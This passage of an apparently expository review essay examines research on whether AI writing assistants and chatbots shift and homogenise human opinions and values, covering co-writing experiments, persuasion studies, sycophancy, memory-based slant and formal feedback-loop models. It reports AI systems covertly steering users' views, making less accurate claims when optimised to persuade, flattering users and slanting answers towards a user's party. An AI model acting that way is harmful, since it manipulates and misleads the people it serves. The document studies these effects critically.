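None of these studies shows that anyone's values changed. Agarwal and colleagues came closest to testing this, because their participants answered a short questionnaire about values, such as tradition and power, after writing. The researchers used the answers only to confirm that the Indian and American groups differed. They could also have compared participants who had used the assistant with those who had not. But with 24 Indian participants in one group and 36 in the other, that comparison would reliably detect only shifts of about three quarters of a standard deviation or more, far larger than one would expect from writing four short texts.

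The studies do give a reason to be careful about inferring people's values from what they write. Suppose a company reads its users' comments to learn what they care about, but most users had a chatbot polish their comments. If polishing has the effect that Sourati and colleagues found, the comments would look more alike than the users are, and more of the users would seem to be Democrats. The company might conclude that its users had come to agree and set its alignment target accordingly. This would be the same measurement error as trusting clicks that a recommender has influenced.

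Other experiments have tested whether an assistant's suggestions also change the writer's own opinions. But even if no writer's opinions changed, changes in expression could affect values, because people learn about traditions partly from what others write. If most accounts of Diwali left out the goddess, a child who knew the festival mainly from those accounts might grow up to value it as a family holiday and not as an act of worship. That change would take a generation, so experiments lasting an hour or less could not detect it.

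## Do moral and political opinions converge too?

A writer can accept an assistant's phrase about a festival without changing her beliefs, but accepting its argument about a public question may change them, especially if she has not made up her mind. Researchers have tested this by giving people writing assistants secretly set up to favor one side.

### From suggested words to opinions

In an early experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote alone. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue that social media is either good or bad. Those who saw suggestions were about twice as likely to argue GPT-3's side as those who wrote alone.

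In a later survey, 45% of those who had written with the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The favourable assistant shifted opinion by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the assistant argued against a participant's view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

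Jakesch and colleagues did not ask for people's opinions before the writing task and surveyed them soon after it, so the experiment cannot show whose opinions changed or how long the changes lasted. They also chose a topic on which few people have entrenched views.

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published a follow-up study in *Science Advances* in March 2026, with 2,582 participants in two experiments. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) reports that 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in education, some of them with an AI assistant that favoured the tests. Those who used the assistant ended almost half a point closer to its position, on a five-point scale, than those who wrote alone. Reading a list of the same arguments before writing shifted views less. About 30% of those with the assistant accepted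 none of its suggestions, but their views shifted too.

In the second experiment, the researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before each wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. People with a biased assistant moved towards its position, while people without one did not move. The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, roughly three quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced.

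The researchers did not test whether the shift lasted for weeks or months. They also made the assistants far more one-sided than an ordinary product is likely to be. The experiments therefore show that a biased assistant could shift its users' opinions, and that a warning label may not prevent this.

### Moral advice

A chatbot can influence people more directly when they ask it what is right. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* reports an online experiment in which ChatGPT's advice on a moral dilemma influenced people's judgments whether or not it came with an argument. Agreement reached by following advice given without an argument would not meet Mill's condition, because the people who agreed would not have compared any opinions.

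Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, tested whether such changes last. They recruited 53 young adults in Hong Kong, who rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale. In one scenario, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. Each participant then discussed four scenarios with a chatbot that tried to change their ratings, arguing for leniency if they had rated the act above 5 and for strictness if they had rated it below 5. They discussed another four with a chatbot that avoided moral questions.

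Ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Among the 26 participants who had rated some acts above the midpoint and others below it, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for the milder acts and fell from 7.5 to 7.1 for the more serious ones. Two weeks later the averages were 4.7 and 7.0. The differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant, although Teng and colleagues describe the effect as growing over time. Participants found the persuasive chatbot no more convincing than the neutral one.

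People who give an extreme rating often give a milder one the next time, even if nobody has argued with them. Teng and colleagues report that additional checks ruled this out as the explanation. The ratings moved closer together, but only because the researchers had told the chatbot to push everyone towards the middle. The study is good evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments for two weeks, but it doesn't provide evidence that ordinary chatbots make those judgments more alike.

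An ordinary chatbot can still influence a decision through which considerations it mentions. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) gave 200 Americans real dilemmas from people seeking advice. Some participants discussed a dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told the chatbots not to recommend a decision or promote any values. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the same three models had helped to write. Everyone then wrote advice and answered a standard questionnaire that measures how important people consider 19 values.

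Compared with reading the list, talking to any of the three chatbots shifted people's priorities from their relations with others towards personal interests, by 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. Most of the change came from *self-enhancement*, the group of values concerned with achievement and power. One would expect this direction from the Reddit dilemmas, in which three models' answers favoured growth over connection. If the woman discussed her father's illness with one of these chatbots, she might end up giving her career a little more weight, even if the chatbot had carefully presented both sides.

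The differences between the groups had almost disappeared when participants advised someone on a new dilemma without AI. Rahman and colleagues distinguish the values active during a particular decision from a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years. A temporary shift can still matter if it comes just before someone decides whether to accept a job abroad.

### How long political persuasion lasts

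The largest experiments concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, and told the models which side to argue for. The most persuasive version of GPT-4o moved people by almost 12 points on a 100-point scale of agreement. Conversations with GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model.

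Models persuaded people more by giving information than by using psychological techniques. Telling a model to provide facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive, while telling it to appeal to the listener's moral values made it less persuasive. But the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, so people who came to agree after such conversations would not necessarily be better informed.

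A month later, 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. Longer follow-ups show further decay. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), 2,782 people rated their attitudes again five to ten months after a conversation. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

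However, people who use chatbots may hear similar arguments many times. Suppose a person has one persuasive conversation on the same issue every month, each with the same immediate effect, and 40% of the accumulated effect remains from one month to the next. The total then levels off at 1/(1 − 0.4), or about 1.7 times the effect of one conversation. This estimate may be too low, because at that rate almost nothing would be left of a single conversation's effect after ten months, whereas about 15% remained in the longer study. It could also be too high, because the tenth conversation probably has less effect than the first. None of these experiments tested repeated exposure over months.

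### Why persuasion is not yet convergence

Persuasion makes people more alike only if it narrows the spread of their opinions. Suppose four people rate a policy at 2, 4, 6 and 8 out of 10. The table shows how their ratings could change after they talk to a chatbot.

| What happens | Ratings afterwards | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody moves | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.2 |
| Chatbot argues for 10, and everyone moves equally | 3, 5, 7, 9 | 6 | 2.2 |
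| Chatbot argues for 10, and opponents move most | 4, 5, 7, 8 | 6 | 1.6 |
| Chatbot argues for 10, and supporters move most | 2, 5, 7, 10 | 6 | 2.9 |
| Chatbot argues for 5, and everyone moves one point towards it | 3, 5, 5, 7 | 5 | 1.4 |

The average rises by one point in all three cases where the chatbot argues for 10, so researchers who reported only the average could not tell these cases apart. In the last case, they would find no effect, although opinions converge more than in any other case.

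In general, the variance of opinions afterwards equals the variance before, plus the variance of the shifts, plus twice the covariance between people's starting opinions and their shifts. The covariance is negative when people who start low move up more than people who start high. When opponents move most, for example, the sum is 5 + 0.5 − 3 = 2.5, half the original variance. The variance of the shifts is never negative, so opinions spread out if people react to a chatbot in different ways that are unrelated to their starting opinions. Opinions converge only if people far from the chatbot's view move towards it enough to outweigh this scatter.

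Most persuasion experiments focus on changes in average opinion. The co-writing experiments compared groups with and without an assistant, and the main results of Hackenburg and colleagues are also average shifts. Studies that measure how far apart people's opinions are have mixed results.

In the most useful of these studies for political opinions, *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) recruited 4,088 Americans to discuss 65 policy proposals with models from six companies, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1. They didn't tell the models to persuade anyone. The proposals had already featured in *deliberative polls*, in which a representative group of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and discusses the issues in small groups. About 44% of those who discussed the proposals with a chatbot said the conversation had changed their views.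 Average opinion tended to move in the same direction as in the deliberative polls, and the researchers found no reliable differences between the six models' effects.

Opinions did not converge, however. On a scale from 0 to 10, the standard deviation of opinions rose by about 0.1 after people talked to a chatbot, while it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise may be due to chance, since it was not significantly larger than in a control group that talked to a chatbot about travel. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by 0.31 points in the polls but did not change detectably after the chatbot conversations.

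A likely reason for the difference is that people in a deliberative poll meet their opponents, while a chatbot user talks only to the chatbot. The AI mediator that Tessler and colleagues tested did increase agreement, but it also worked by showing people what others in their group thought. Rival companies' chatbots may therefore push users in a similar direction without bringing them closer together.

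Rahman and colleagues found the same combination for values. The three chatbots moved people's priorities in very similar directions, but the researchers detected no convergence in the pattern of people's values or in the advice people wrote. With only about 50 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a small change.

### Sycophancy and the gap between opposite sides

A sycophantic chatbot might push people's opinions apart, since it would side with both the woman and her brother. *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers* (Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues, 2024) tested five early chatbots with opinionated messages and found that all of them tended to agree, some more often than others.

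Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested how AI sycophancy affects people's choices. They gave 1,510 Americans ten decisions each, drawn from a set of 30. These included how much money to give a stranger and whether to support a policy that raised both incomes and prices. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first talked to GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes.

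The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62% of the considerations they raised supported the user's initial leaning, but they still brought people's choices closer together. Without a chatbot, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions were 1.03 standard deviations apart on average. Talking to a chatbot reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth, and both sides moved by similar amounts. Conlon and Schwardmann had asked 249 researchers for predictions, and 82% expected the gap to widen.

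The gap probably shrank because people who lean one way have often overlooked reasons to go the other way. If four in ten of the chatbot's points support the opposite side, some will be new to the user. In tasks with a correct answer, talking to the chatbot made people more accurate, so part of the narrowing came from people correcting mistakes. But the gap shrank about as much in moral decisions as in others.

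When Conlon and Schwardmann made the chatbot more sycophantic by telling it to make users feel confident in their leanings, the share of considerations supporting the user's leaning rose to 77%. The gap between the two sides was no longer detectably smaller than without a chatbot, but it did not widen. Participants found the more flattering chatbot less useful and less enjoyable, which is mildly reassuring about what companies will sell. Tests of 54 other models showed no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time.

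These findings don't contradict *DeliberationBench*. The gap between two sides can shrink while the overall spread grows, if people within each side react differently. The topics also differed, and many people have a settled view on taxes, while few have one on how to divide three dollars with a stranger. Conlon and Schwardmann cite a 2025 study by Rathje and colleagues, which found that standard chatbots had no effect on attitudes to four highly polarized political issues. Chatbots may moderate people's choices mainly on questions those people haven't yet thought much about or taken sides on.

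Personal quarrels may be another exception. In a 2025 study by Cheng, Lee and colleagues, people who discussed a past conflict with a deliberately sycophantic AI were less willing to repair the relationship than people whose AI was designed to push back. The study had no comparison group that didn't talk to an AI, so it does not show whether a normal chatbot makes quarrels worse. For the siblings, being slightly less willing to call each other could matter more than anything a chatbot told them about duty.

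### Memory and the choice of a chatbot

A chatbot that remembers its users can also give different people different answers. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (CITP Blog, 2026) describes a test that Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy ran just before the US midterm elections. The researchers had 160 ChatGPT users in five states put the same political questions to their own accounts, twice with memory on and twice with it off. Two AI judges then rated each answer for partisan slant without knowing which answers were which.

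With memory on, ChatGPT's answers leaned towards the user's own party by 0.10 standard deviations more than with memory off. The judges found an open recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice, and the slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized. These results are preliminary, the effect is small, and the researchers did not test whether the answers changed anyone's mind. But the difference works against convergence, because Democrats and Republicans who asked the same question got slightly different accounts of the same election.

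Deliberately tailoring an AI's messages to each user seems to make it only slightly more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues gave models information about the people they were talking to, or trained them on such information, persuasion increased by less than half a point on average. Personalization may therefore matter more for which views a chatbot promotes to each user than for how persuasive it is.

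Distrust can also make a chatbot less persuasive. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a model tried to correct political misconceptions. Warning participants beforehand that it was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 23% to 28%. In the autocomplete experiments, by contrast, warnings made no difference. People may discount an opponent's open argument more readily than a suggestion that appears in their own sentence, or warnings may work only when people are told that the bias is against their own side.

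If distrust leads people to choose chatbots that share their politics, the chatbots would move the two camps towards different positions. Jakesch and colleagues showed this effect on a small scale by randomly assigning people to assistants with opposite views. The two groups ended about 0.4 standard deviations apart. People who chose their own assistants would start further apart, and each assistant would mostly reinforce what its users already believed.

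A chatbot can also be designed to reduce hostility between the camps. *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026) tested chatbots that were given a party identity and a position on an issue the participant cared about. Chatbots whose positions defied expectations of their party reduced polarization, though most of the effects did not last. As with the rearranged feeds on X, people can feel more warmly towards opponents without agreeing with them more.

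### Values in whole populations

Any effect of AI would come on top of much larger changes in values that began before chatbots existed. Jackson and Medvedev found that countries diverged most on questions that set individual freedom against obedience to the group. Between the first and last rounds of the World Values Survey, the spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality can be justified and by 61% on whether euthanasia can be.

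Opinions in two societies can shift in the same direction while the gap between them widens. Canada and Hong Kong both roughly doubled their income per person between 2000 and 2020. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, so the gap between them grew by half.

Neighbouring countries have become more alike during the same period. The link between geographical closeness and similar values rose from 0.16 in the survey's first round to 0.35 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 would be a very strong link. Countries whose citizens agree more with one another also tend to differ more from the rest of the world. Sweden and Norway have moved towards consensus on one set of values, and China and Ghana on another. Convergence within a country could therefore make it easier to set an alignment target for that country and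 harder to set one for the whole world.

Earlier technologies such as films, television and the internet also gave people reason to expect global convergence, because they made it easier to learn about the United States than about any other foreign country. Jackson and Medvedev reviewed earlier research and found no clear evidence that foreign media lead people to accept foreign values, partly because people often prefer national and regional programmes. But the same chatbot model can talk to people in many countries in their own languages. If its answers were similar everywhere, a preference for local content would offer less protection against convergence.

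No study described here has detected an effect of AI on a whole population's values, and Jackson and Medvedev's data end too early to show one. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for a loss of diversity in real conversations with ChatGPT, but what people type to a chatbot doesn't measure their values.

The eighth round of the World Values Survey will provide early evidence, but it could easily miss a modest effect. The survey has questioned roughly 1,500 people per country in each round. With perfect random samples of that size, a country's average answer would have to shift by about 0.07 standard deviations between two rounds to be distinguishable from sampling error, and the spread of its answers would have to shrink by about 5%. Pooling many countries would make smaller changes detectable.

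Explaining such a change would be harder than detecting it. Chatbot users have also lived through wars, inflation and the aftermath of a pandemic in the same years, and the heaviest users are often younger and better educated than people who don't use chatbots. If their values moved together, researchers would have to find out whether the cause was the chatbots, these events or the users' similar backgrounds.

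## Models of how people and assistants change each other

Most of the effects researchers have measured so far are small or fade within months, but small effects matter more if they compound. A company trains a chatbot on what people write and approve of, the chatbot changes its users slightly, and the company trains the next version on what those users write and approve of. No experiment has followed this loop through several rounds, so researchers study it with mathematical models and simulations. The researchers choose how strongly AI influences people in this work, so it can show what would follow from a given strength and which conditions decide whether people converge, but not how strong the influence really is.

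### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose the woman tells a chatbot that her father could manage with a part-time carer. The company trains the next version on conversations like hers, and a year later the chatbot tells her that a part-time carer is usually enough. She takes this as a second opinion and becomes more confident, although the chatbot's answer is partly based on her own opinion.

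*The Lock-in Hypothesis*, by Qiu, He and colleagues, proves a theorem about this kind of double counting. In its model, one AI adviser and *N* − 1 people try to estimate an unknown quantity. At each step, every person takes a new, imprecise measurement and combines all her measurements so far with the adviser's latest estimate. The adviser combines the estimates of all the people. Each estimate comes with a degree of confidence, and more confident estimates count for more. The adviser multiplies each person's stated confidence by a trust factor λ₁, and each person multiplies the adviser's by λ₂. A factor of 0.1 means that only a tenth of the stated confidence counts. Both sides mistakenly treat what they hear as independent evidence, when much of it came from them.

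The outcome depends on whether (*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ is greater than 1. With 101 agents and trust of 0.1 in each direction, it is exactly 1. If the adviser starts with 100 units of confidence, each of the 100 people adds 10 units to her own. The adviser then adds 1 unit from each person, so the old evidence returns as the full 100 units. If trust is 0.11 each way, the 100 units come back as 121, and after ten round trips they have become about 670. New measurements arrive only at a steady rate, so they soon carry almost no weight.

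Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate settles on the true value at or below the threshold, and that the chance of this happening above it is zero. In all 15 of their simulations with the product at 1.1, the group became confident of a wrong value. This kind of lock-in doesn't require anyone to hold anything fixed, unlike the kind MacAskill fears, which could come from AI systems that keep their goals unchanged.

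People's opinions converge both below the threshold, because they have all been measuring the same thing, and above it, because they have all been listening to the same adviser. An observer who saw only the convergence could not tell which was the cause.

The theorem also doesn't determine how wrong the group will be. The group's early estimate pools many people's measurements, and if 100 people make independent errors, their average is typically off by only a tenth as much as one person's measurement. The greater danger is that the group can no longer correct itself if the facts change or if everyone's early measurements were wrong in the same direction.

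Qiu and colleagues point out that a chatbot with millions of users does not necessarily cross the threshold, because people usually give each individual less weight as a group grows. If the adviser averages its users' views, λ₁ is 1/(*N* − 1), and the product is λ₂ however many users there are. The loop then amplifies itself only if people trust the adviser more than they trust themselves.

### A simulated crowd and a year of real conversations

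Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with opinions expressed in words, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether a falling population is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and stated its own, and each person then updated theirs. On all four topics, varied opinions converged near one end of a scale from 0 to 1, at about 0.1 or 0.9.

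The instructions probably contributed to these extreme results. They told the simulated people that the authority had expertise and limited each opinion to fewer than ten words. They also required an unambiguous stance and ruled out calling the issue complex, whereas real people can say they are unsure.

Language models may also converge because they are already inclined towards certain opinions. Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, tested which mechanisms explain how opinions change when language models talk to one another. Including a model's pull towards a particular opinion on each topic reduced the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. A hundred copies of one language model might therefore drift towards the same opinion even without an authority, in a way that a hundred people would not.

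Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with OpenAI's models through one website over about a year. They used software to extract 5.4 million concepts from the conversations and arrange them in a tree, with related concepts on neighbouring branches. They then measured how far apart the concepts in users' messages were, concentrating on the 2.5% of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

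The diversity of these value-laden concepts fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. When the researchers included all concepts, diversity fell for both. They suggest that people may have used the stronger and weaker models for different tasks, though they doubt that this fully explains the difference.

If the loop were responsible, diversity should fall faster after each new version, because OpenAI would have trained it on more recent human data. On the main measure, the trend bent downwards at all three version changes in the data, but other measures gave less consistent results for the last change. Among the most active 1% of users, all six estimates of the effect were negative, and two were statistically significant.

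Qiu and colleagues are unsure why the drops happened. A new version may write better essays or refuse more requests, which would immediately change what people ask for without changing what they believe. Someone who asks about the death penalty for a school essay adds a value-laden concept to the data without revealing their view of it. The analysis is therefore more a reason to run experiments with real users, as Qiu and colleagues propose, than evidence that values have narrowed.

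### Four forces on a person's values

In the lock-in theorem, everyone is looking for the same fact. The model by Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind represents values instead, and different values can suit different people. Each simulated person has a position on a set of scales and a personal assistant that keeps an estimate of that position. Four forces change the person's position at every step.

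| Force | Where it moves her | Default strength |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration | In a random direction | 0.001 |
| Social influence | Towards the average of the people she is connected to | 0.05 |
| The assistant | Towards its estimate of her values | 0.1 |
| Learning from experience | Towards the values that suit her circumstances | 0.05 |

For the last three forces, a strength of 0.05 closes 5% of the gap at each step. The assistant also updates its estimate, by default closing 10% of the gap between the estimate and her current values. These figures are assumptions, and a step could stand for a day or a year, so only the relative strengths of the forces matter.

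Suppose the woman lives in a city where ambitious people do well, so that +1 suits her on the scale from family duty to personal ambition. Her brother lives in a small town where families depend on one another, and −1 suits him. They settle at those values if they never speak, but at +1/3 and −1/3 if they do speak and social influence is as strong as learning. At +1/3, she is 2/3 of a unit from both +1 and her brother, so at each step her experience moves her up by 0.05 × 2/3 and his influence moves her down by the same amount.

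With much stronger social influence, both end up close to 0. Each is then about one unit from the values that suit them, so the average squared distance is about 1, which is the variance of +1 and −1. Tomašev and colleagues prove that, for any number of people, when social influence overwhelms learning, everyone moves to the average of the values that suit the population, and the average squared distance equals the variance of those values. This equals the variance floor for a single AI policy, but here the distance arises because people have become alike.

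A developer who needed one policy for both siblings might welcome the change. Now that their values are +1/3 and −1/3, a policy of 0 gives an average loss of 1/9 by those values, compared with 1 when they held +1 and −1. But the average squared distance between the values they hold and the values that suit their lives has risen from 0 to 4/9.

In this model, convergence helps the population when the same values suit everybody, because contact with others cancels out some of the random changes in each person's values.

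### An assistant that remembers who you were

The siblings have so far converged without AI, and giving each of them a personal assistant does not change where they settle. Once their circumstances stop changing, each assistant's estimate catches up with its user, and the assistant's pull disappears.

The assistant matters while circumstances are changing, because its estimate of the woman's values is always slightly out of date. Suppose the values that suit her drift steadily in one direction. At each step, her own learning closes 5% of the gap between her values and the ones that suit her, so without an assistant she stays 20 steps' worth of drift behind. With an assistant at the default settings, she stays 40 steps' worth behind. The assistant's estimate trails her by ten steps' worth of drift, and it pulls her back by 10% of that distance, or one step's worth, at each step. Her learning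 therefore has to supply two steps' worth of movement to produce one, which takes a gap twice as large.

A personal assistant of this kind mainly keeps people close to how they were in the past. It would not make the woman more like her brother, and it would slow any change in either of them, including a change that made them more alike. This suggests that personalization preserves existing differences between people but makes it somewhat harder for them to adapt.

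An assistant that learns faster does less harm. If it closed half the gap at each step instead of a tenth, the woman's lag would fall from 40 to 24 times the speed of the drift. Tomašev and colleagues therefore favour assistants that update quickly and reduce their influence when a user's circumstances change suddenly, though they warn that rapid adjustment could make the system swing back and forth.

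### Values that a developer sets

The result changes when the developer gives every assistant some values of its own, for example through a constitution. Tomašev and colleagues extend the model so that the developer's values pull on each assistant's estimate alongside the user's. If the two pulls are equally strong, the estimate settles halfway between the user's values and the developer's. Because the estimate never catches up with the user, the assistant keeps pulling her towards the developer's position.

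The table applies this to the siblings, with a developer whose values are at 0 and the default strengths for everything else. The loss from a single policy is based on the siblings' final values.

| Siblings in contact? | Assistants | Where the siblings settle | Loss from the best single policy | Squared distance from what suits them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Personal | +1 and −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yes | Personal | +1/3 and −1/3 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
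| No | Partly developer-set | +1/2 and −1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Yes | Partly developer-set | +1/4 and −1/4 | 0.06 | 0.56 |

Even if the siblings never speak, their assistants halve the distance between them. This assumes, as in the third row, that the assistants' pull is as strong as people's learning from their own lives. If the pull were only a tenth as strong, the siblings would settle at about +0.91 and −0.91.

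A developer's values could also be at +1, the same as the woman's. She would then stay at +1 while her brother moved from −1 to 0. The distance between them would again halve, but only he would have moved. The models that Zhang and colleagues tested all fell on the secular and self-expressive side of the human average, so a devout user's position is more like the brother's than the woman's.

Companies could produce a common centre without meaning to. In another extension, two siblings never speak, but each has an assistant that learns from its own user and from the other assistant's output. Jiang and colleagues suspected something similar when they found that different companies' models gave such similar answers. If the assistants learn from each other as fast as from their users, the siblings settle at about +0.43 and −0.43.

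### Influence that travels through other people

An AI can also reach people who never consult it, by changing what others post. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine language models from five families to draft or improve social media posts on contested topics while keeping their meaning. The models still shifted the opinions the posts expressed, for example in favour of gun control and against atheism. Different families mostly shifted them in similar directions.

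The researchers then modelled a network in which each person's opinion is a weighted average of her original opinion and the opinions she sees in her contacts' posts. When an AI edits the posts, it acts as an "invisible neighbor" that influences everyone and whose position never changes. Suppose people give a weight of 30% to their original opinions, and editing moves each post a tenth of the way towards the AI's position. In the simplest version of the model, average opinion eventually shifts by 1.9 times as much as a single round of editing shifts the average post, because people absorb the edited opinions and then write posts that the AI edits again. In simulations on a real network of about 80,000 Twitter users, the shift was up to 8.9 times as large.

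Whether this editing makes people more alike depends on who reads whom. According to the same equations, if everybody reads everybody, the editing moves all opinions by the same amount and leaves their spread unchanged. If two camps read only their own members' posts, the editing in this example shrinks the gap between them by about 19%. A shared editor would therefore narrow differences most between groups that have little contact, whose differences would otherwise be most likely to survive.

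*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies whose views such a system spreads. In the model, each person starts with one independent clue about some fact. People then repeatedly average their beliefs with those of their contacts, while an AI learns from everyone's current beliefs and feeds a weighted average back to them. People end up agreeing with each other whether or not there is an AI, and the researchers measure how far the shared belief is from the average of the original clues.

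Suppose one of two groups is twice as large as the other, so its clues should get two thirds of the weight in the shared belief. If people mostly talk to their own group, the larger group's clues get more than that, and close to four fifths when the groups hardly mix. If an AI's training gives the larger group more than four fifths of the weight, the AI makes the shared belief worse than it would be without AI, and the damage grows as the groups become more segregated. Giving the smaller group extra weight helps only when segregation is moderate.

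Acemoglu and colleagues also find that if the AI updates too quickly, no range of training weights improves the shared belief across all the societies they consider, while some range does if it updates slowly. The advice to build assistants that learn fast comes from a model of a different system, a personal assistant, which holds its user to her old values if it learns slowly. The AI in Acemoglu and colleagues' model learns from everyone, so if it learns quickly, it returns the population's current errors to the whole population before people can correct them.

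Their result for smaller systems is more encouraging. If each community has its own AI, trained on the topics that community knows best and trusted mainly on those topics, beliefs about every topic are more accurate than without AI. Replacing these local systems with a single global one makes beliefs about at least one topic less accurate.

### What changes when the assumptions change

These models give clear results because they leave things out, and some omissions favour one conclusion. Tomašev and colleagues assume that there is a best set of values for each person's circumstances, and that keeping up with it is good. By that standard, an early abolitionist in a slaveholding society would have been badly adapted. The researchers acknowledge that their assumption fails when a society changes for the worse, for example by eroding human rights. In that case, an assistant would protect people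 by holding them to their earlier values.

People also help create the circumstances they adapt to. In a further version of the model, institutions move towards the population's average values while the population adapts to the institutions. If institutions respond to people as strongly as people learn from experience, society changes at half the speed that outside pressures such as new technology would otherwise produce, and at a third of that speed with assistants at the default settings. Assistants that held each user back a little would therefore also slow the changes their users were trying to keep up with.

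Another questionable assumption is that influence works smoothly on everyone. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reanalyses data on people who repeatedly updated their beliefs with an AI, and finds that many reported beliefs did not move at all, while a smaller number moved more strongly. Such uneven shifts can spread opinions out even while the average moves towards the AI's position.

Tomašev and colleagues add that people may refuse to listen to those who are too different from them, and note that separate clusters can then survive. For example, if the siblings ignored anyone more than 1.5 units away, they would stay at +1 and −1. But a developer-set assistant at 0 could influence both of them. Once it had brought them within 1.5 units of each other, they would start to listen to each other and would end up at +1/4 and −1/4. An assistant with moderate values might therefore start a convergence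 that the siblings would not have started themselves.

The models also leave out backlash against the AI itself, which the rise and fall of "delve" suggests they should include. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (Geng and Trotta, 2025) found that the word began to decline in research abstracts soon after people identified it as typical of ChatGPT in early 2024. "Significant", which was already common and so is a weaker sign of AI use, kept rising. Writers may have been avoiding "delve", but *Beyond Via* (2026) reports that newer models have also abandoned it, and *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* favours that explanation. In either case, the feedback loop did not keep growing, because somebody corrected it. But people had noticed the words, and a slow change in values would be harder to notice.

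Most of these models also contain only one AI, or many assistants that work in the same way. Suppose the woman uses an assistant whose developer's values are at +1 and her brother uses one whose developer's values are at −1. If the siblings stay in contact and the other strengths are unchanged, they settle at +1/2 and −1/2, further apart than the +1/3 and −1/3 they would reach if developers didn't set the assistants' values. Assistants with opposite values would partly undo the convergence that comes from the siblings talking to each other.

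Tsirtsis and colleagues found that real products can differ in this way. The models they used to edit posts about abortion tended to make the posts more favourable to it. But when they reproduced a feature on X that uses the chatbot Grok to explain posts, Grok's explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than posts in favour of abortion rights. They traced the difference to one instruction from X to challenge "mainstream narratives", and the bias was no longer statistically significant once they removed it. The test covered only 78 posts, but it shows that a company can change the direction of such influence by adding one instruction.

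Finally, the main version of the lock-in theorem assumes that everyone trusts the adviser equally and that this trust never changes. Qiu and colleagues extend the result to trust that varies between people and over time, provided it changes slowly and the feedback loop always stays strong enough to amplify itself. A scandal that made millions of people abandon a chatbot in a week would violate the first condition, and a gradual loss of confidence could eventually violate the second.

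In the model by Tomašev and colleagues, people use an assistant less when its estimate of their values no longer matches them. This offers little protection, because the user compares the estimate with her current values and not with her changing circumstances. An assistant that has slowed the change in her values therefore still matches them closely. With the default settings and a steady drift, the mismatch is so small that the chance of using the assistant stays at 99.8%. A sycophantic assistant would make even a larger mismatch harder to see.

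### When a loop makes people more alike

Taken together, the models do not predict that feedback between people and AI always makes people more alike. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, list conditions that should determine whether it does. They define *delegation* as adopting an AI's recommendation in an important decision with little checking, thought or comparison with alternatives. They stress that existing studies mostly cover what people say they do or would do, so nobody knows how common delegation is.

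People should converge more if a few companies provide most of the models, if different models give similar advice, and if many people act on that advice. Personalized answers and differences in what people ask and the situations they describe should weaken this convergence. Other safeguards include models from different cultures, deliberate checking of the AI's answers, and distrust of algorithms.

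Several of these conditions have to hold at once. Suppose 60% of people with an ailing parent consult a chatbot, half of them describe so little of their situation that they get the same standard advice, and a fifth of those act differently as a result. The standard advice would then have changed what only 6% of people with an ailing parent did. If everyone consulted a chatbot and followed its advice, but half still got answers that fitted their own circumstances, the figure would be 50%. The evidence so far is strongest on whether models are similar to each other and weakest on whether their advice changes what people do.

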